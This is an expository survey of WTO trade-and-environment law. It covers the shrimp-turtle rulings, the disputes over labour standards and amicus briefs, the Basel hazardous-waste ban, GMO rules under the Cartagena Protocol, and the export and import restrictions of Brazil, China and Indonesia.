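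The complainants argued that "exhaustible natural resources" meant things like minerals, because living creatures reproduce. The Appellate Body answered that a species can reproduce and still die out. It interpreted the phrase, written in 1947, in light of present-day concerns, citing the preamble of the 1994 WTO Agreement, which names sustainable development as an objective, and treaties that refer to living resources. No one denied that the turtles were in danger. All seven species were on the list of animals threatened with extinction under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife.

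The Appellate Body only partly answered the question, raised in the tuna cases, of whether a country may protect animals outside its own territory. It found a sufficient link to the United States because the five species covered by Section 609 all migrate and all occur in US waters, but it declined to say whether paragraph (g) has a territorial limit.

The law also "related to" conservation, because trawling was a significant cause of turtle deaths and Congress and the State Department had drawn the ban fairly narrowly, exempting farmed shrimp, cold-water shrimp and shrimp caught in hand-hauled nets. American trawlers worked under similar rules and faced penalties for breaking them, so the measure also met the requirement for domestic restrictions.

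The ban failed under the chapeau, because of the way American officials had applied it. The Appellate Body found five faults.

US officials demanded that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as the American one. Section 609 required only a comparable programme, and under the State Department's own guidelines officials were supposed to consider other protection measures, but in practice they looked only for a TED requirement. A government may set a single rule for its own citizens, but it may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt that rule without asking whether it suits their conditions. The United States also refused shrimp caught with TEDs if it came from an uncertified country, which was hard to reconcile with protecting turtles and suggested that the real aim was to change other governments' laws.

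The United States had negotiated a turtle convention for the Americas by September 1996, which showed that agreement was possible. It did not propose a similar agreement to the four complainants until after that, months after the ban had started to apply to them, although Section 609 called for negotiations with all the countries concerned.

The United States also gave countries unequal notice, with three years to comply for the first 14 and four months for the rest. It justified the shorter period by saying that TEDs had improved in the meantime, but the Appellate Body pointed out that governments still had to pass laws, organise enforcement and equip their fleets. India said it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States could not blame the judge who had set the deadline, because a state is responsible for what its courts do.

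American experts had also put far more effort into teaching the first 14 countries to use TEDs. Thailand said that an embassy official brought a diagram of the device in February 1996, and that American specialists came to a workshop in October, five months after the ban took effect. But the United States said that Malaysia had withdrawn a workshop invitation at the last minute, and that Pakistan had declined to attend a workshop in Bangladesh.

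Finally, the applicants got no fair hearing in a process the Appellate Body called "singularly informal and casual". They had no formal chance to answer objections, received no written reasons and could not appeal. A country learned it had failed when its name was missing from the published list.

The Appellate Body held that the differences in treatment, taken together, were unjustifiable discrimination, and that the rigid standard and poor procedure were arbitrary discrimination. It therefore did not decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. As in the tuna case, the exporters won without a finding that the United States had acted to protect its own industry.

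### New guidelines, and Malaysia's second challenge

Congress did not change the law, but the State Department's *Revised Guidelines for the Implementation of Section 609 of Public Law 101-162* (1999) changed how officials applied it. A country could now obtain a certificate without requiring TEDs if it showed that its own programme was comparably effective, and officials had to explain any planned refusal and consider the country's reply. Shrimp caught with TEDs in uncertified countries could also enter under certain conditions. Environmental groups sued over that concession in *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans* (2002, WILDLEX) and lost on appeal.

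The United States also joined talks on turtles in the complainants' own region. In July 2000, at Kuantan in Malaysia, governments agreed on a memorandum of understanding to conserve the turtles of the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, and it took effect in September 2001. The memorandum is not legally binding, and signing it does not give a country access to the American shrimp market. It covers nesting beaches, egg collection and habitats as well as fishing gear, so it is closer to the complainants' idea of turtle protection than Section 609 was.

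Malaysia, without the other three, asked a WTO panel to rule that the United States had still not complied. It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before imposing a ban, and should lift the existing one in the meantime. Malaysia lost in June 2001 and again on appeal on 22 October (Pruzin 2001). The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith with the exporters, as it had in the Americas, but did not have to reach an agreement. Otherwise any country could have blocked the ban by refusing to sign. The Appellate Body also accepted that asking for a programme "comparable in effectiveness" gave exporters enough flexibility. The ban would stay lawful only while the United States kept trying for an agreement.

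### A checklist for a lawful unilateral measure

The rulings of 1998 and 2001 can be turned into eight questions about any restriction that a country adopts on its own and defends under Article XX:

1. Does the measure serve an aim listed in Article XX, and is the country that adopts it itself connected to the harm?
2. Does it cover the goods that cause the harm and let in those that do not?
3. Do the country's own producers face comparable restrictions?
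4. Did the country make serious offers to negotiate with all affected exporters, on similar terms, before enforcing the measure?
5. Does it accept other methods that work about as well, and consider the conditions in each exporting country?
6. Do all exporters get similar and workable deadlines?
7. Do they get similar help in complying?
8. Can an exporting country put its case, receive reasons for a refusal and ask for a review?

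The Appellate Body never listed these questions itself, and they do not carry equal weight. It judged the unequal deadlines and unequal help by their cumulative effect, so a small difference might be excusable. But it treated the inflexible standard as a breach in its own right. The third question comes from paragraph (g), and not every other exception includes it as a separate condition. A measure defended under Article XXI, the security exception, would not face the same test, because that article has no chapeau.

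### Who won

All four complainants welcomed the result of the 1998 ruling but attacked its reasoning at the meeting that adopted it, according to SUNS (1998), a bulletin on trade negotiations. They had good cause, because the panel's approach would have required the United States to give up the policy, while the appeal ruling required it only to apply the policy more fairly and showed other importing countries how to do the same.

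The charge of protectionism fits this case poorly. American shrimpers had to use TEDs before most foreign ones did, and the US government argued in court against the deadline that hurt the Asian exporters most. The ban also exempted farmed shrimp, which competed with the American catch and, according to the United States, made up most of the complainants' production. Total US shrimp imports in 1996 stayed within 1% of the average for the previous three years, and their average price fell from $9.52 to $9.30 a kilogram. The complainants were right, though, that the United States had treated them worse than the Caribbean countries and was imposing its own rules on them. The 1999 guidelines met much of the second objection, at least on paper.

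The four countries have gained little access for their trawled shrimp. According to the State Department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), none of them had a certificate in April 2026, so only their farmed shrimp could enter. Twelve countries held certificates for programmes comparable to the American one. Eight of these were among the original 14, which had received the longer deadline and more of the training. None of the twelve was in Asia, although Thailand, China and Indonesia had all qualified at the start of 1998. The State Department also admits wild shrimp from particular fisheries in six countries without a certificate: Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Spain.

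## The fights over labour standards and NGO briefs at the WTO, 1996 to 2000

When India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand began the shrimp case in October 1996, developing countries were also resisting a push by the United States and several European governments for the WTO to take up workers' rights. Two years later the shrimp ruling set off another quarrel, over whether campaign groups could send legal arguments to WTO tribunals. Many of the same governments objected in both fights, though neither was about an environmental trade measure, and they again suspected that rich countries would use good causes against them.

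### The social clause

A social clause is a provision in a trade agreement that makes market access depend on respect for labour standards. The GATT has never had a general one. Another paragraph of Article XX lets countries exclude goods made by prison labour, but the GATT has no exception for other labour abuses. In 1994, when ministers met at Marrakesh to sign the agreements that created the WTO, the United States and France pressed to put labour rights on the new organisation's agenda, and developing countries resisted.

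Trade unions made the main case for a clause. In *Globalization and Workers' Rights* (1996), a paper for the WTO's first ministerial conference, the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU) argued that global competition was undermining basic rights at work. It meant the rights in seven "core" conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. These conventions cover union organising, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. They are meant to let workers organise and bargain for themselves, and they do not set a minimum wage.

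Supporters of labour standards thought workers in poor countries had the most to gain, because those countries compete with one another. Suppose factories in two countries sew the same shirt for $5, of which $1 is wages. If workers in one country form a union and win a 20% pay rise, their shirt costs $5.20 and the buyer may move the order to the other country. A government that expects this has a reason to suppress unions. That reason is weaker if both countries must allow unions.

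The governments that opposed the clause saw low wages as a legitimate advantage, often the only one they had in manufacturing. The core standards did not set wages, but they protected the right to form unions, which try to raise them. These governments worried more about enforcement. If a country could lose market access over labour conditions, industries that competed with its exports would have a strong incentive to look for violations. The United States was also an unconvincing judge, since by 1996 it had ratified only one of the seven conventions.

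### The Singapore compromise

Before the Singapore conference in December 1996, the WTO's director-general, Renato Ruggiero, circulated a draft declaration that in effect adopted the American position on labour standards. SUNS (1996) complained that only consensus recommendations were supposed to reach ministers. The WTO had also invited the head of the ILO, Michel Hansenne, to address the conference, but withdrew the invitation after developing countries objected. These countries wanted labour standards left to the ILO, but they probably feared that an ILO speech to trade ministers would itself suggest a link between trade and labour standards.

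Ministers settled the wording at the last minute. In paragraph 4 of the declaration, they renewed their commitment to core labour standards and named the ILO as the body responsible for them. They also agreed to "reject the use of labor standards for protectionist purposes" and said that the comparative advantage of low-wage developing countries "must in no way be put into question", in the text quoted by the Organization of American States (OAS). The WTO and ILO secretariats would continue to collaborate.

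Developing countries disagreed about whether to accept this. According to the Global Policy Forum, some thought any mention of labour in the declaration would let the issue into the WTO, while others thought a firm text would settle it for good. The second group prevailed. The conference chairman, Singapore's trade minister Yeo Cheow Tong, then assured delegates that the paragraph authorised no new work and would not give the WTO any competence over labour standards.

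But the promise of no further work was only in the chairman's speech. Yeo had explained that the labour text belonged in the declaration because a chairman's text "does not have the political force of a Ministerial Declaration" (SUNS, 1996). By the same reasoning, the promise had less political force than the paragraph it interpreted. Khor reported in *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin* that delegations were already giving the press conflicting accounts of what they had agreed.

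### The statement against linkage

The United States and the EU raised labour standards again before the WTO's Seattle conference in late 1999. The United States proposed a WTO working group on trade and labour, while the EU preferred a joint WTO-ILO forum and ruled out sanctions.

That September a group of economists and campaigners circulated the *Third World Intellectuals and NGOs' Statement Against Linkage*. In *Enough Is Enough*, Mehta (1999) gives the text and names the five drafters, who included the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati and Muchkund Dubey, a former Indian foreign secretary. The statement had 103 signatories before publication. It was partly meant to rebut the idea that only corporations and bad governments opposed linkage.

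The statement divides the supporters of linkage into protectionist lobbies, which want to raise costs in poor countries, and groups with sincere moral aims. It cites the choice of issues as evidence that the lobbies were in control. Child labour was on the list, but American clothing sweatshops and the treatment of migrant farm workers in the United States were not. Only about 12% of American workers belonged to a union, yet nobody proposed treating this as a sign that employers were suppressing unions. The statement also questions why trade sanctions should punish India and Bangladesh for failing to end child labour when no one would use them against the United States for allowing the execution of juvenile offenders.

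This is good evidence that the agenda was selective, but it doesn't show that the standards themselves were protectionist. A ban on forced labour may be right even if the country demanding it has other faults. The statement answers the sincere groups separately, arguing that a single instrument cannot serve two aims and that using the WTO for both would damage both trade liberalisation and the moral cause. It proposes sending labour standards to the ILO, children's rights to UNICEF and environmental standards to the UN Environment Programme, with each agency publishing regular, impartial reviews of every country.

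The obvious objection was that the ILO could not force anyone to comply. The drafters replied that it had lost its enforcement powers when the United States left (from 1977 to 1980) and that governments could give it new ones. Two ILO actions gave their argument some support. In 1998 the ILO declared that all its members must respect the core principles, whether or not they had ratified the conventions. In 2000 it used its strongest power for the first time, asking members to review their relations with Myanmar to make sure they were not abetting forced labour there. It has used that power very rarely since, so the case for leaving enforcement to the ILO is still weak.

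The statement's warning about a precedent was better founded. The Uruguay Round had already brought patents and other intellectual property into the WTO over the objections of many developing countries. The drafters regarded those rules as a transfer of income from poor countries to rich ones, and expected labour and environmental groups to ask for the same favour companies had received.

Most of the signatories were academics, quite a few at American and British universities, and they could not speak for workers in the South. Unions there were divided. South Africa's largest federation, COSATU, supported a social clause, while the main Indian federations opposed one. The unions in favour answered that governments which opposed linkage in the name of the poor often restricted the unions that poor workers tried to form. They also said that a country which respected union rights needed protection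 from neighbours that did not. The governments could therefore fairly claim that much opinion in their countries rejected linkage, but not that their workers did.

### Seattle

The Seattle conference opened on 30 November 1999 amid large street protests, including a march by tens of thousands of union members. President Clinton told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that the proposed working group should develop core labour standards, that every trade agreement should include them, and that he would ultimately favour sanctions for violations. American officials tried to play this down, because they had formally proposed only a group to study the subject.

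Developing countries had suspected that a study group would be the first step towards sanctions, and the president's remark described that sequence. It made their negotiators much less willing to accept even a weak text on labour.

The talks collapsed on 3 December without a declaration. The conference had problems besides Clinton's stance on labour standards, and any of them might have been enough to prevent a deal. The EU and major farm exporters were far apart on agricultural subsidies. The United States refused to reopen the rules on anti-dumping duties, the extra charges on imports sold below their normal value. Developing countries wanted changes to the Uruguay Round agreements before they took on new subjects, and many of them were shut out of the small meetings where a few governments drafted the text. In Third World Network's *No Legitimacy or Credibility in Seattle Process and Results*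 (1999), campaign groups from the South accused the major powers of stampeding developing countries into a declaration they had had little chance to shape. The labour dispute made a deal harder to reach, but there is no good reason to think that ministers would have agreed without it.

### Labour standards move to bilateral agreements

The opponents won at the multilateral level. When ministers launched a new round of talks at Doha in 2001, they only reaffirmed the Singapore paragraph on labour standards. According to the WTO, none of its councils or committees works on the subject.

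The United States pursued linkage in smaller agreements instead. Its free trade agreement with Jordan, signed in October 2000, put labour obligations in the main text and made them subject to its dispute procedure. Later American agreements went further, and the EU added labour chapters to its own agreements, usually without trade sanctions. These obligations have been difficult to enforce. In 2017, the United States lost the first labour case to reach a ruling under one of its free trade agreements, because it had not proved that Guatemala's failure to enforce its labour law was sustained or recurring and affected trade.

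Developing countries had more bargaining power in the WTO, where decisions need consensus and they made up over two-thirds of the members. A country negotiating alone with the United States or the European Union lacks that majority, and may have to accept the labour chapter if it wants market access badly enough.

### How outsiders gained a route to WTO tribunals

An amicus curiae brief (Latin for "friend of the court") is a submission by someone who is not a party to the case. The WTO's dispute rules do not mention such briefs, but they allow a panel to "seek" information from any individual or body. In the shrimp case, the panel reasoned that it could not accept briefs it had not sought. The Appellate Body called this reading "unnecessarily formal and technical" and held that panels could accept or reject unsolicited briefs as they saw fit.

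Although many governments protested, the Appellate Body went further. In a 2000 dispute over American duties on British steel, it decided that it could accept briefs directly, because no rule prohibited this and it had the power to draw up its own working procedures. According to Third World Network, the two briefs in that appeal came from American steel industry associations, and the Appellate Body found that it did not need them. The first outsiders to benefit from the decision were therefore lobbyists for an industry defending its own protection, which did little to reassure exporters.

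*NGOs Have More Rights Now Than WTO Members!* (Raghavan, 2000) reported that by July 2000 India, Mexico, Malaysia, Hong Kong and Australia were all objecting to NGO briefs in appeals. They complained that NGOs had more rights in appeals than some WTO members. A member that had not joined a case as a third party at the panel stage could not take part in the appeal, but any organisation in the world could now ask the Appellate Body to read its arguments.

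### The asbestos procedure

The argument over briefs from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) reached its peak in a case about asbestos, which causes cancer. France had banned it, and Canada, a major producer, challenged the ban at the WTO. The panel received five NGO submissions, considered two and ruled for France. Canada appealed.

On 27 October 2000 the Appellate Body, expecting more briefs, asked the governments in the case whether it should adopt a procedure for handling them. Canada, the European Communities and Brazil answered that this was for WTO members to decide. The United States welcomed the idea, and Zimbabwe, another asbestos producer, had no particular objection. On 7 November the Appellate Body adopted a procedure for this appeal only, and the WTO put it online the next day.

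Under the procedure, anyone who wanted to file a brief first had to apply for permission by noon on 16 November, in no more than three pages. Applicants had to describe their membership, aims, funding and any links to the governments in the case, identify the legal points they would address, and explain how they would add to what the parties had already said. Those who got permission would have until 27 November to file up to 20 pages of legal argument.

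The Appellate Body meant the procedure to keep the expected briefs in order. But according to Raghavan (2000), in *General Council meet on Appellate Body and NGO amicus petitions*, the WTO secretariat also told more than 600 NGOs on its mailing list about the procedure, and several took this as an invitation to submit briefs.

The Appellate Body refused all 17 applications. It rejected six as late and the other 11 for not complying sufficiently with the requirements, but did not specify in its report which requirements they had failed to meet. It also returned 13 briefs from organisations that had not used the procedure. The published deadline was noon, with no time zone specified, and the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat complains in *The WTO* that two applications from anti-asbestos groups missed it because officials applied Central European time.

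### The General Council meeting of 22 November

The developing countries' informal group, chaired by Egypt, asked for a special session of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. By the time the Council met, the Appellate Body had decided to refuse the applications. The governments wanted to stop the procedure from becoming a precedent.

*Will Appellate Body listen to "strong signal" from General Council?* (Raghavan, 2000) details the developing countries' side. Egypt's ambassador, Fayza Aboulnaga, said that the Appellate Body had exceeded its procedural powers and was in effect amending the dispute rules. Its members were supposed to be experts in trade law, so it was hard to see why they needed outside help with legal questions. Uruguay agreed that only member governments could decide the matter. According to *Civil Society Groups Spark Power Battle within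 WTO* (Capdevila, 2000), Uruguay's ambassador, Carlos Pérez del Castillo, saw a change in the balance between the WTO's institutions.

India made the fullest legal case against accepting the briefs. Its ambassador, Srinivasan Narayanan, recalled that in November 1993 negotiators had considered letting panels invite written views from interested persons, but had rejected the idea because of overwhelming opposition. He argued that the Appellate Body was now introducing what they had rejected. The United States, which had made the proposal, replied that it had withdrawn it only because the existing text seemed to cover the point. If India's account of the negotiations is right, its argument is strong. The Appellate Body could reasonably say that nothing forbade briefs, but a failed proposal is at least some evidence that governments had not agreed to them.

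Only the United States backed the Appellate Body, arguing that a real case was a good place to try out a procedure. Canada, Brazil, Hong Kong and the South-East Asian countries all objected, so the opposition included rich members as well as poor ones. At the end the chairman, Norway's Kare Bryn, said he would tell the Appellate Body to exercise "extreme caution".

### Who would have benefited?

Developing countries objected to the briefs on practical as well as legal grounds. Egypt said that the system would probably benefit organisations with time, money and easy access to WTO documents, most of them in rich countries. Brazil warned that it would favour governments whose citizens and companies were better funded and more influential. Hong Kong calculated that 20 briefs of 20 pages each would mean 400 pages of legal argument to answer within days, which a small trade ministry could hardly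 manage.

The appeal ruling names everyone who tried to participate, so part of this can be checked. The table sorts them by country and treats South Africa and South Korea as developing countries. It counts submissions, some of which were joint.

| Based in | Sent a brief without applying | Applied on time | Applied late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Developed countries | 5 | 8 | 3 |
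| Result | All returned | All refused | All refused |

Developed countries supplied 11 of the 17 applications. The short deadline seems to have hurt developing countries more, since half of their applications were late, compared with three of the eleven from developed countries, though these numbers are very small. But the table lists 13 different applicants or senders from developing countries and 16 from developed ones, counting the Korea Asbestos Association once although it appears twice.

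Developing and developed countries differed more sharply in who made the submissions. Judging by their names, 11 of the 13 from developing countries were asbestos businesses or their associations, such as pipe manufacturers in India and a mine in Swaziland. The other two were a university centre in Argentina and an Indian group called Only Nature Endures. About ten submissions from developed countries came from environmental and health groups, unions, lawyers and academics. Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature were part of a joint application by seven organisations, all based in Europe.

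The governments were right that open access would mostly amplify Northern campaigners, though wrong if they thought no one in their own countries would use it. The Southern companies wanted to oppose the French asbestos ban, and a government worried about green protectionism might have been glad of their help. But the asbestos industry was well organised, so this one case can't show who would apply in a dispute over fish or forests.

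Evidence from a longer period supports the governments' view. Charwat (2016), in *Who participates as amicus curiae in World Trade Organisation dispute settlement*, classified 99 submissions in disputes reported between 1996 and 2014 and found that repeat players from developed countries dominated. Some of them filed jointly with NGOs from developing countries. This may have brought in views that would otherwise have gone unheard, but the better-funded partner still had most of the expertise.

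### Admissible but rarely used

The Appellate Body upheld the French ban in March 2001 without accepting any of the outside briefs, but it never withdrew its claim that it could accept them. In a 2002 dispute between Peru and the European Communities over sardines, it accepted a brief from Morocco, a WTO member that had not joined the case. This partly answered India's complaint that NGOs had more rights than governments, although the Appellate Body found that it did not need Morocco's legal arguments.

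Since then tribunals have mostly avoided the issue. Li (2025), in *Trade, Law and Development*, lists many cases in which they set briefs aside as unnecessary or unhelpful, often without detailed reasons. In 2004 a panel on Canadian timber refused to consider unsolicited briefs because WTO members had no consensus on how to treat them. According to Squatrito (2017), cited in Konomi, Gjipali and Perola (2023), *Effectiveness and legitimacy of Amicus Curiae submission before WTO judiciary organs*, tribunals considered 18.5% of the 98 briefs filed between 1998 and 2014, and the Appellate Body considered only one.

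Squatrito finds that a brief's chances of being considered depend heavily on whether one of the governments in the dispute endorses it. Several panels have said they will read a brief only as part of a government's own submission. NGOs therefore need a government to take up their argument. Developing-country negotiators gave campaigners similar advice in 2000, when they told them to lobby their own governments.

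## Environmental trade restrictions that developing countries wrote or defended themselves

In March 1994, developing countries won agreement to a ban on sending hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, one of the broadest environmental trade restrictions attempted until then. The G77, their main negotiating group at the United Nations, had proposed it. Developing countries also led the campaign for a treaty that lets importers refuse genetically modified seeds, and Brazil, China and Indonesia have each defended trade restrictions of their own at the WTO on environmental grounds. Governments that opposed environmental trade restrictions in principle would hardly have done any of this, so their objection to the tuna and shrimp bans must have been narrower, and may have been about who gets to decide on such restrictions.

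### Hazardous waste: consent or a ban

In 1987 and 1988 Italian waste traders shipped thousands of drums of toxic waste under false descriptions to Koko, a small river port in southern Nigeria. A local man let them keep the drums in his yard for about $100 a month. The Nigerian government found out in June 1988, after Nigerian students in Italy read about the dump in the Italian press. It recalled its ambassador, seized an Italian ship and made dumping punishable by life imprisonment. Italy took the waste back, but one of the ships carrying it, the *Karin B*, spent weeks looking for a European port that would let it in.

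In May 1988 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the predecessor of the African Union, had already declared the dumping of foreign waste a crime against Africa. African governments therefore went into the negotiations for the Basel Convention, the UN treaty on trade in hazardous waste, wanting a ban. The treaty that governments adopted in March 1989 relied mainly on prior informed consent, which works like this:

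1. The exporting country notifies the importing country, and any country the waste will cross, in writing. The notice describes the waste and what will happen to it.
2. The importing country replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. The importing country also confirms that the exporter has a contract under which someone will handle the waste safely.
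4. The exporting country may not let the shipment leave until it has the consent and the confirmation. If the contract later falls through, it must normally make sure that the exporter takes the waste back.

The treaty also lets a country such as Nigeria announce that it refuses all hazardous waste, and other parties must then stop their exporters from sending it any. African governments doubted that this was enough, because consent depends on the official who gives it. A poor country may have no laboratory to check what is in a drum, and a trader who saves hundreds of dollars a tonne can afford a large bribe. An export ban takes the decision away from that official.

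The OAU wrote its own treaty, the Bamako Convention, in January 1991. Its parties must prohibit all imports of hazardous waste from outside Africa, including radioactive waste and products that the manufacturing country has banned on health or environmental grounds. Trade in waste between African parties can continue with prior informed consent. But a regional treaty could bind only African governments, and another duty to police ports did little for the governments least able to carry it out. The convention did not enter into force until 1998, and its parties did not hold their first conference until 2013. Membership is also uneven. In April 2026 the Basel Action Network's *Country Status*, a table kept by an American campaign group, listed Angola under Bamako but showed no ratification of the later worldwide ban, while Algeria had ratified the ban but was not listed under Bamako.

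The worldwide ban put the duty on the exporters. Several rich countries questioned whether the decision of March 1994 was legally binding, so the Basel parties adopted it again as a treaty amendment on 22 September 1995. It covers exports from the EU, Liechtenstein and members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. The amendment bans exports for final disposal, such as landfill, and allowed exports for recycling only until the end of 1997, according to the text in the UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024). Supporters saw it as help for countries that could not control imports of waste they could not handle safely, according to the Basel Convention secretariat's notice *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts*.

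The ban took 24 years to become law. For much of that time, governments argued about whether it needed ratification by three-quarters of the countries that were parties in 1995 or three-quarters of all current parties, a number that kept rising. Indonesia and Switzerland brokered a settlement in 2011 in favour of the 1995 count, and Croatia's ratification in September 2019 met that threshold. The ban took effect on 5 December 2019. By then 98 countries had ratified it, according to the Basel Action Network's *Long Awaited Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries* (2019). The main convention had 187 parties, according to Sellar's *Basel Convention*. The EU had written the ban into its own law long before it took effect internationally.

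The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia stayed out, and so did India, Brazil and Mexico, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries*. At the first meeting of the Basel parties, in 1992, an Indian delegate had told the industrial countries to keep their own waste. But India also has a large industry that recovers metal from other countries' scrap, old batteries and ships, and the ban doesn't distinguish between a dump and a competent recycler.

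Staying out does not protect that industry from the ban. *Basel Ban Amendment to Restrict International Trade in Hazardous Recyclables*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that a rich country that has ratified must stop its exports to every country outside the listed group, whether or not the destination has joined. If a German dealer wants to sell used lead batteries to an Indian smelter, Germany must refuse even if the Indian government agrees. Under prior informed consent, India would have decided for itself. The ban was a joint decision that the G77 had asked for, but it still overrides the wishes of individual developing countries in the way they had complained about elsewhere. Its defenders can answer that the ban only works if governments cannot exempt individual shipments, because traders would otherwise go back to looking for the weakest official.

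### Genetically modified organisms

The second treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, kept the consent model. It governs trade in living modified organisms (LMOs), such as genetically modified seeds. Negotiators divided mainly by what their countries sold. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, all exporters of farm goods, formed the Miami Group. Nearly all the other developing countries joined the Like-Minded Group, whose chief negotiator was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the head of Ethiopia's environment authority.

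Tewolde's group wanted importers to be able to refuse any living modified organism before it arrived, even where the science was unsettled, and to consider the effects on small farmers. The Miami Group feared that governments would use precaution as an excuse to shut out cheap grain. Developing countries usually made this charge of green protectionism, but here it was made against them. The talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Governments finished the text in Montreal in January 2000, eight weeks after the WTO talks failed in Seattle.

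The result was a compromise with a strict procedure for seeds and a loose one for food. Before the first shipment of an LMO meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can make the exporter pay for. It may refuse even if the evidence of harm is uncertain, and a failure to reply doesn't count as consent. The exporter can ask it to reconsider if new evidence appears.

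The procedure does not apply to grain for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade and was the Miami Group's concern. A country that approves a new modified crop only has to post the decision in a shared database within 15 days, and shipping papers must state that a cargo "may contain" LMOs. Importers can still refuse the grain under their own laws, but exporters do not have to wait for their permission. Countries without such laws can announce that they will decide case by case.

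The Like-Minded Group's position is hard to reconcile with the objection to process-based measures, since a modified soybean may look and taste like any other. But its members could reasonably answer that a modified seed carries its altered genes into the importer's fields, where they may spread to local plants, whereas a can of tuna is the same whether or not dolphins were killed in catching it. Argentina took a different position. In 2003 it joined the United States and Canada in a WTO complaint against the EU's delays in approving modified crops, and they won most of it in 2006. The panel declined to apply the Protocol because not all the governments in the dispute had ratified it.

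### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

Brazil came closest to winning under Article XX. A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre with a new tread, and a car tyre can normally be retreaded only once. If a local firm retreads a worn Brazilian tyre, that tyre stays in use. If Brazil imports a European retread instead, the Brazilian tyre is dumped now and the European one a few years later. Dumped tyres collect rainwater, where mosquitoes that spread dengue and other diseases breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. Brazil banned imported retreads for these reasons, and the European Communities, whose retreaders lost the market, complained to the WTO in 2005.

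In 2007 both the panel and the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was "necessary" to protect health under paragraph (b). Brazil could not say how many lives the ban saved, but it didn't need to, because keeping out short-lived tyres was likely to reduce the number of waste tyres. The European Communities proposed better landfills and incinerators as alternatives. The Appellate Body answered that these carried their own risks and dealt with the waste only after it existed.

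Brazil lost because of two exceptions to the ban. The first was for retreads from Mercosur, the South American customs union, which Brazil let in because Uruguay had won a case against the ban before a Mercosur tribunal, where Brazil had not raised a health defence. The second came from court orders that allowed Brazilian retreaders to import used tyres as raw material, more than 10 million of them in 2005. A retread made in Brazil from a European casing adds as much waste as one made in Europe, so these imports undercut Brazil's argument for the ban and favoured local firms.

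The panel had accepted the Mercosur exception because few tyres entered under it. The Appellate Body rejected this approach and examined the reason for each exception. Brazil had allowed the Mercosur imports because of a tribunal ruling and the used-tyre imports because of court orders. Neither reason had anything to do with reducing waste, so both exceptions were unjustifiable discrimination under the chapeau, however many tyres they let in. In 2009 Brazil's supreme court stopped the used-tyre imports, and the government told the WTO that the ban now applied to tyres from all countries. Brazil kept its policy by making it stricter, which deprived its retreaders of cheap casings.

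### China and the test of equal limits

Brazil had restricted imports, whereas China and Indonesia restricted exports of their own minerals. The natural defence for such export limits is paragraph (g), on exhaustible resources, which requires limits at home as well because export limits alone may conserve little. Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of ore, sells 60 abroad and uses 40. If it only cuts exports to 30, the other 30 tonnes go onto the home market, where the price falls and local factories buy more. Foreign factories pay more, and miners may still dig up nearly 100 tonnes. If the government instead caps mining at 70 tonnes and lets anyone bid for the ore, it conserves 30 tonnes without favouring local factories over foreign ones.

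The Appellate Body does not demand identical burdens on foreign and domestic users, but the home restrictions must be real and must work together with the export limits. (A government that defends an export restriction on security grounds, as the United States does for AI chips, relies on an exception without this test.)

In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged China's export duties and quotas on nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and zinc. China said it was conserving scarce minerals and cutting pollution. China lost on the duties because it had promised to abolish nearly all of them when it joined the WTO in 2001, and the Appellate Body held in January 2012 that Article XX of the GATT did not excuse a breach of that promise. Most older members made no such promise, and the GATT lets them tax exports.

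China's conservation defence of its bauxite quota failed the equal-limits test because China did not effectively restrict its own producers or users at the time. The panel also doubted the pollution argument for restricting coke exports. Making coke pollutes, but China could have regulated the coke ovens directly, and an export quota does not limit pollution from ovens that supply Chinese steelmakers.

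China had a better case on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and wind turbines. It produced over 90% of the world's supply, the mines had poisoned land and water, and it did cap mining and production. It had also cut its export quota by about 40% in 2010. The United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012. The panel accepted that the pollution was serious and that China was entitled to a conservation policy, but found that the quotas were designed for a purpose other than conservation. They limited supply to foreign buyers while leaving more for Chinese buyers, and the caps on mining did not offset this advantage. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August 2014.

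China then did more or less what the rulings implied. It dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May, and moved to a resource tax that applied regardless of who bought the metal. *Risky Futures* (2024), an essay on Indonesia's nickel policy, reports that the trade lawyer Mark Wu had concluded that China was willing to tolerate the pollution if its own high-value industries kept control of the minerals. The evidence on design supports this conclusion and suggests that the quotas were mostly an industrial policy, although the environmental damage was real.

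### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

Indonesia has the world's largest nickel industry. Nickel is used in stainless steel and electric vehicle batteries. Indonesia first banned exports of nickel ore in January 2014. In 2017 it relaxed the ban for low-grade ore, below 1.7% nickel, if the exporter had built or was building a smelter. This concession was due to last until January 2022, but the government banned all nickel ore exports from 1 January 2020. A separate rule requires mining companies to have their ore processed in Indonesia. The EU, whose steelmakers wanted the ore, had asked for consultations in November 2019.

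Indonesia argued that output had grown more than sevenfold in the 2000s and that foreign demand had fed illegal and badly run mines, which left ruined land behind. It relied first on Article XI, which permits temporary export restrictions to prevent a critical shortage of an essential product, and then on Article XX(d), which covers measures needed to enforce other lawful rules, in this case miners' duty to look after the environment. It did not invoke Article XX(g).

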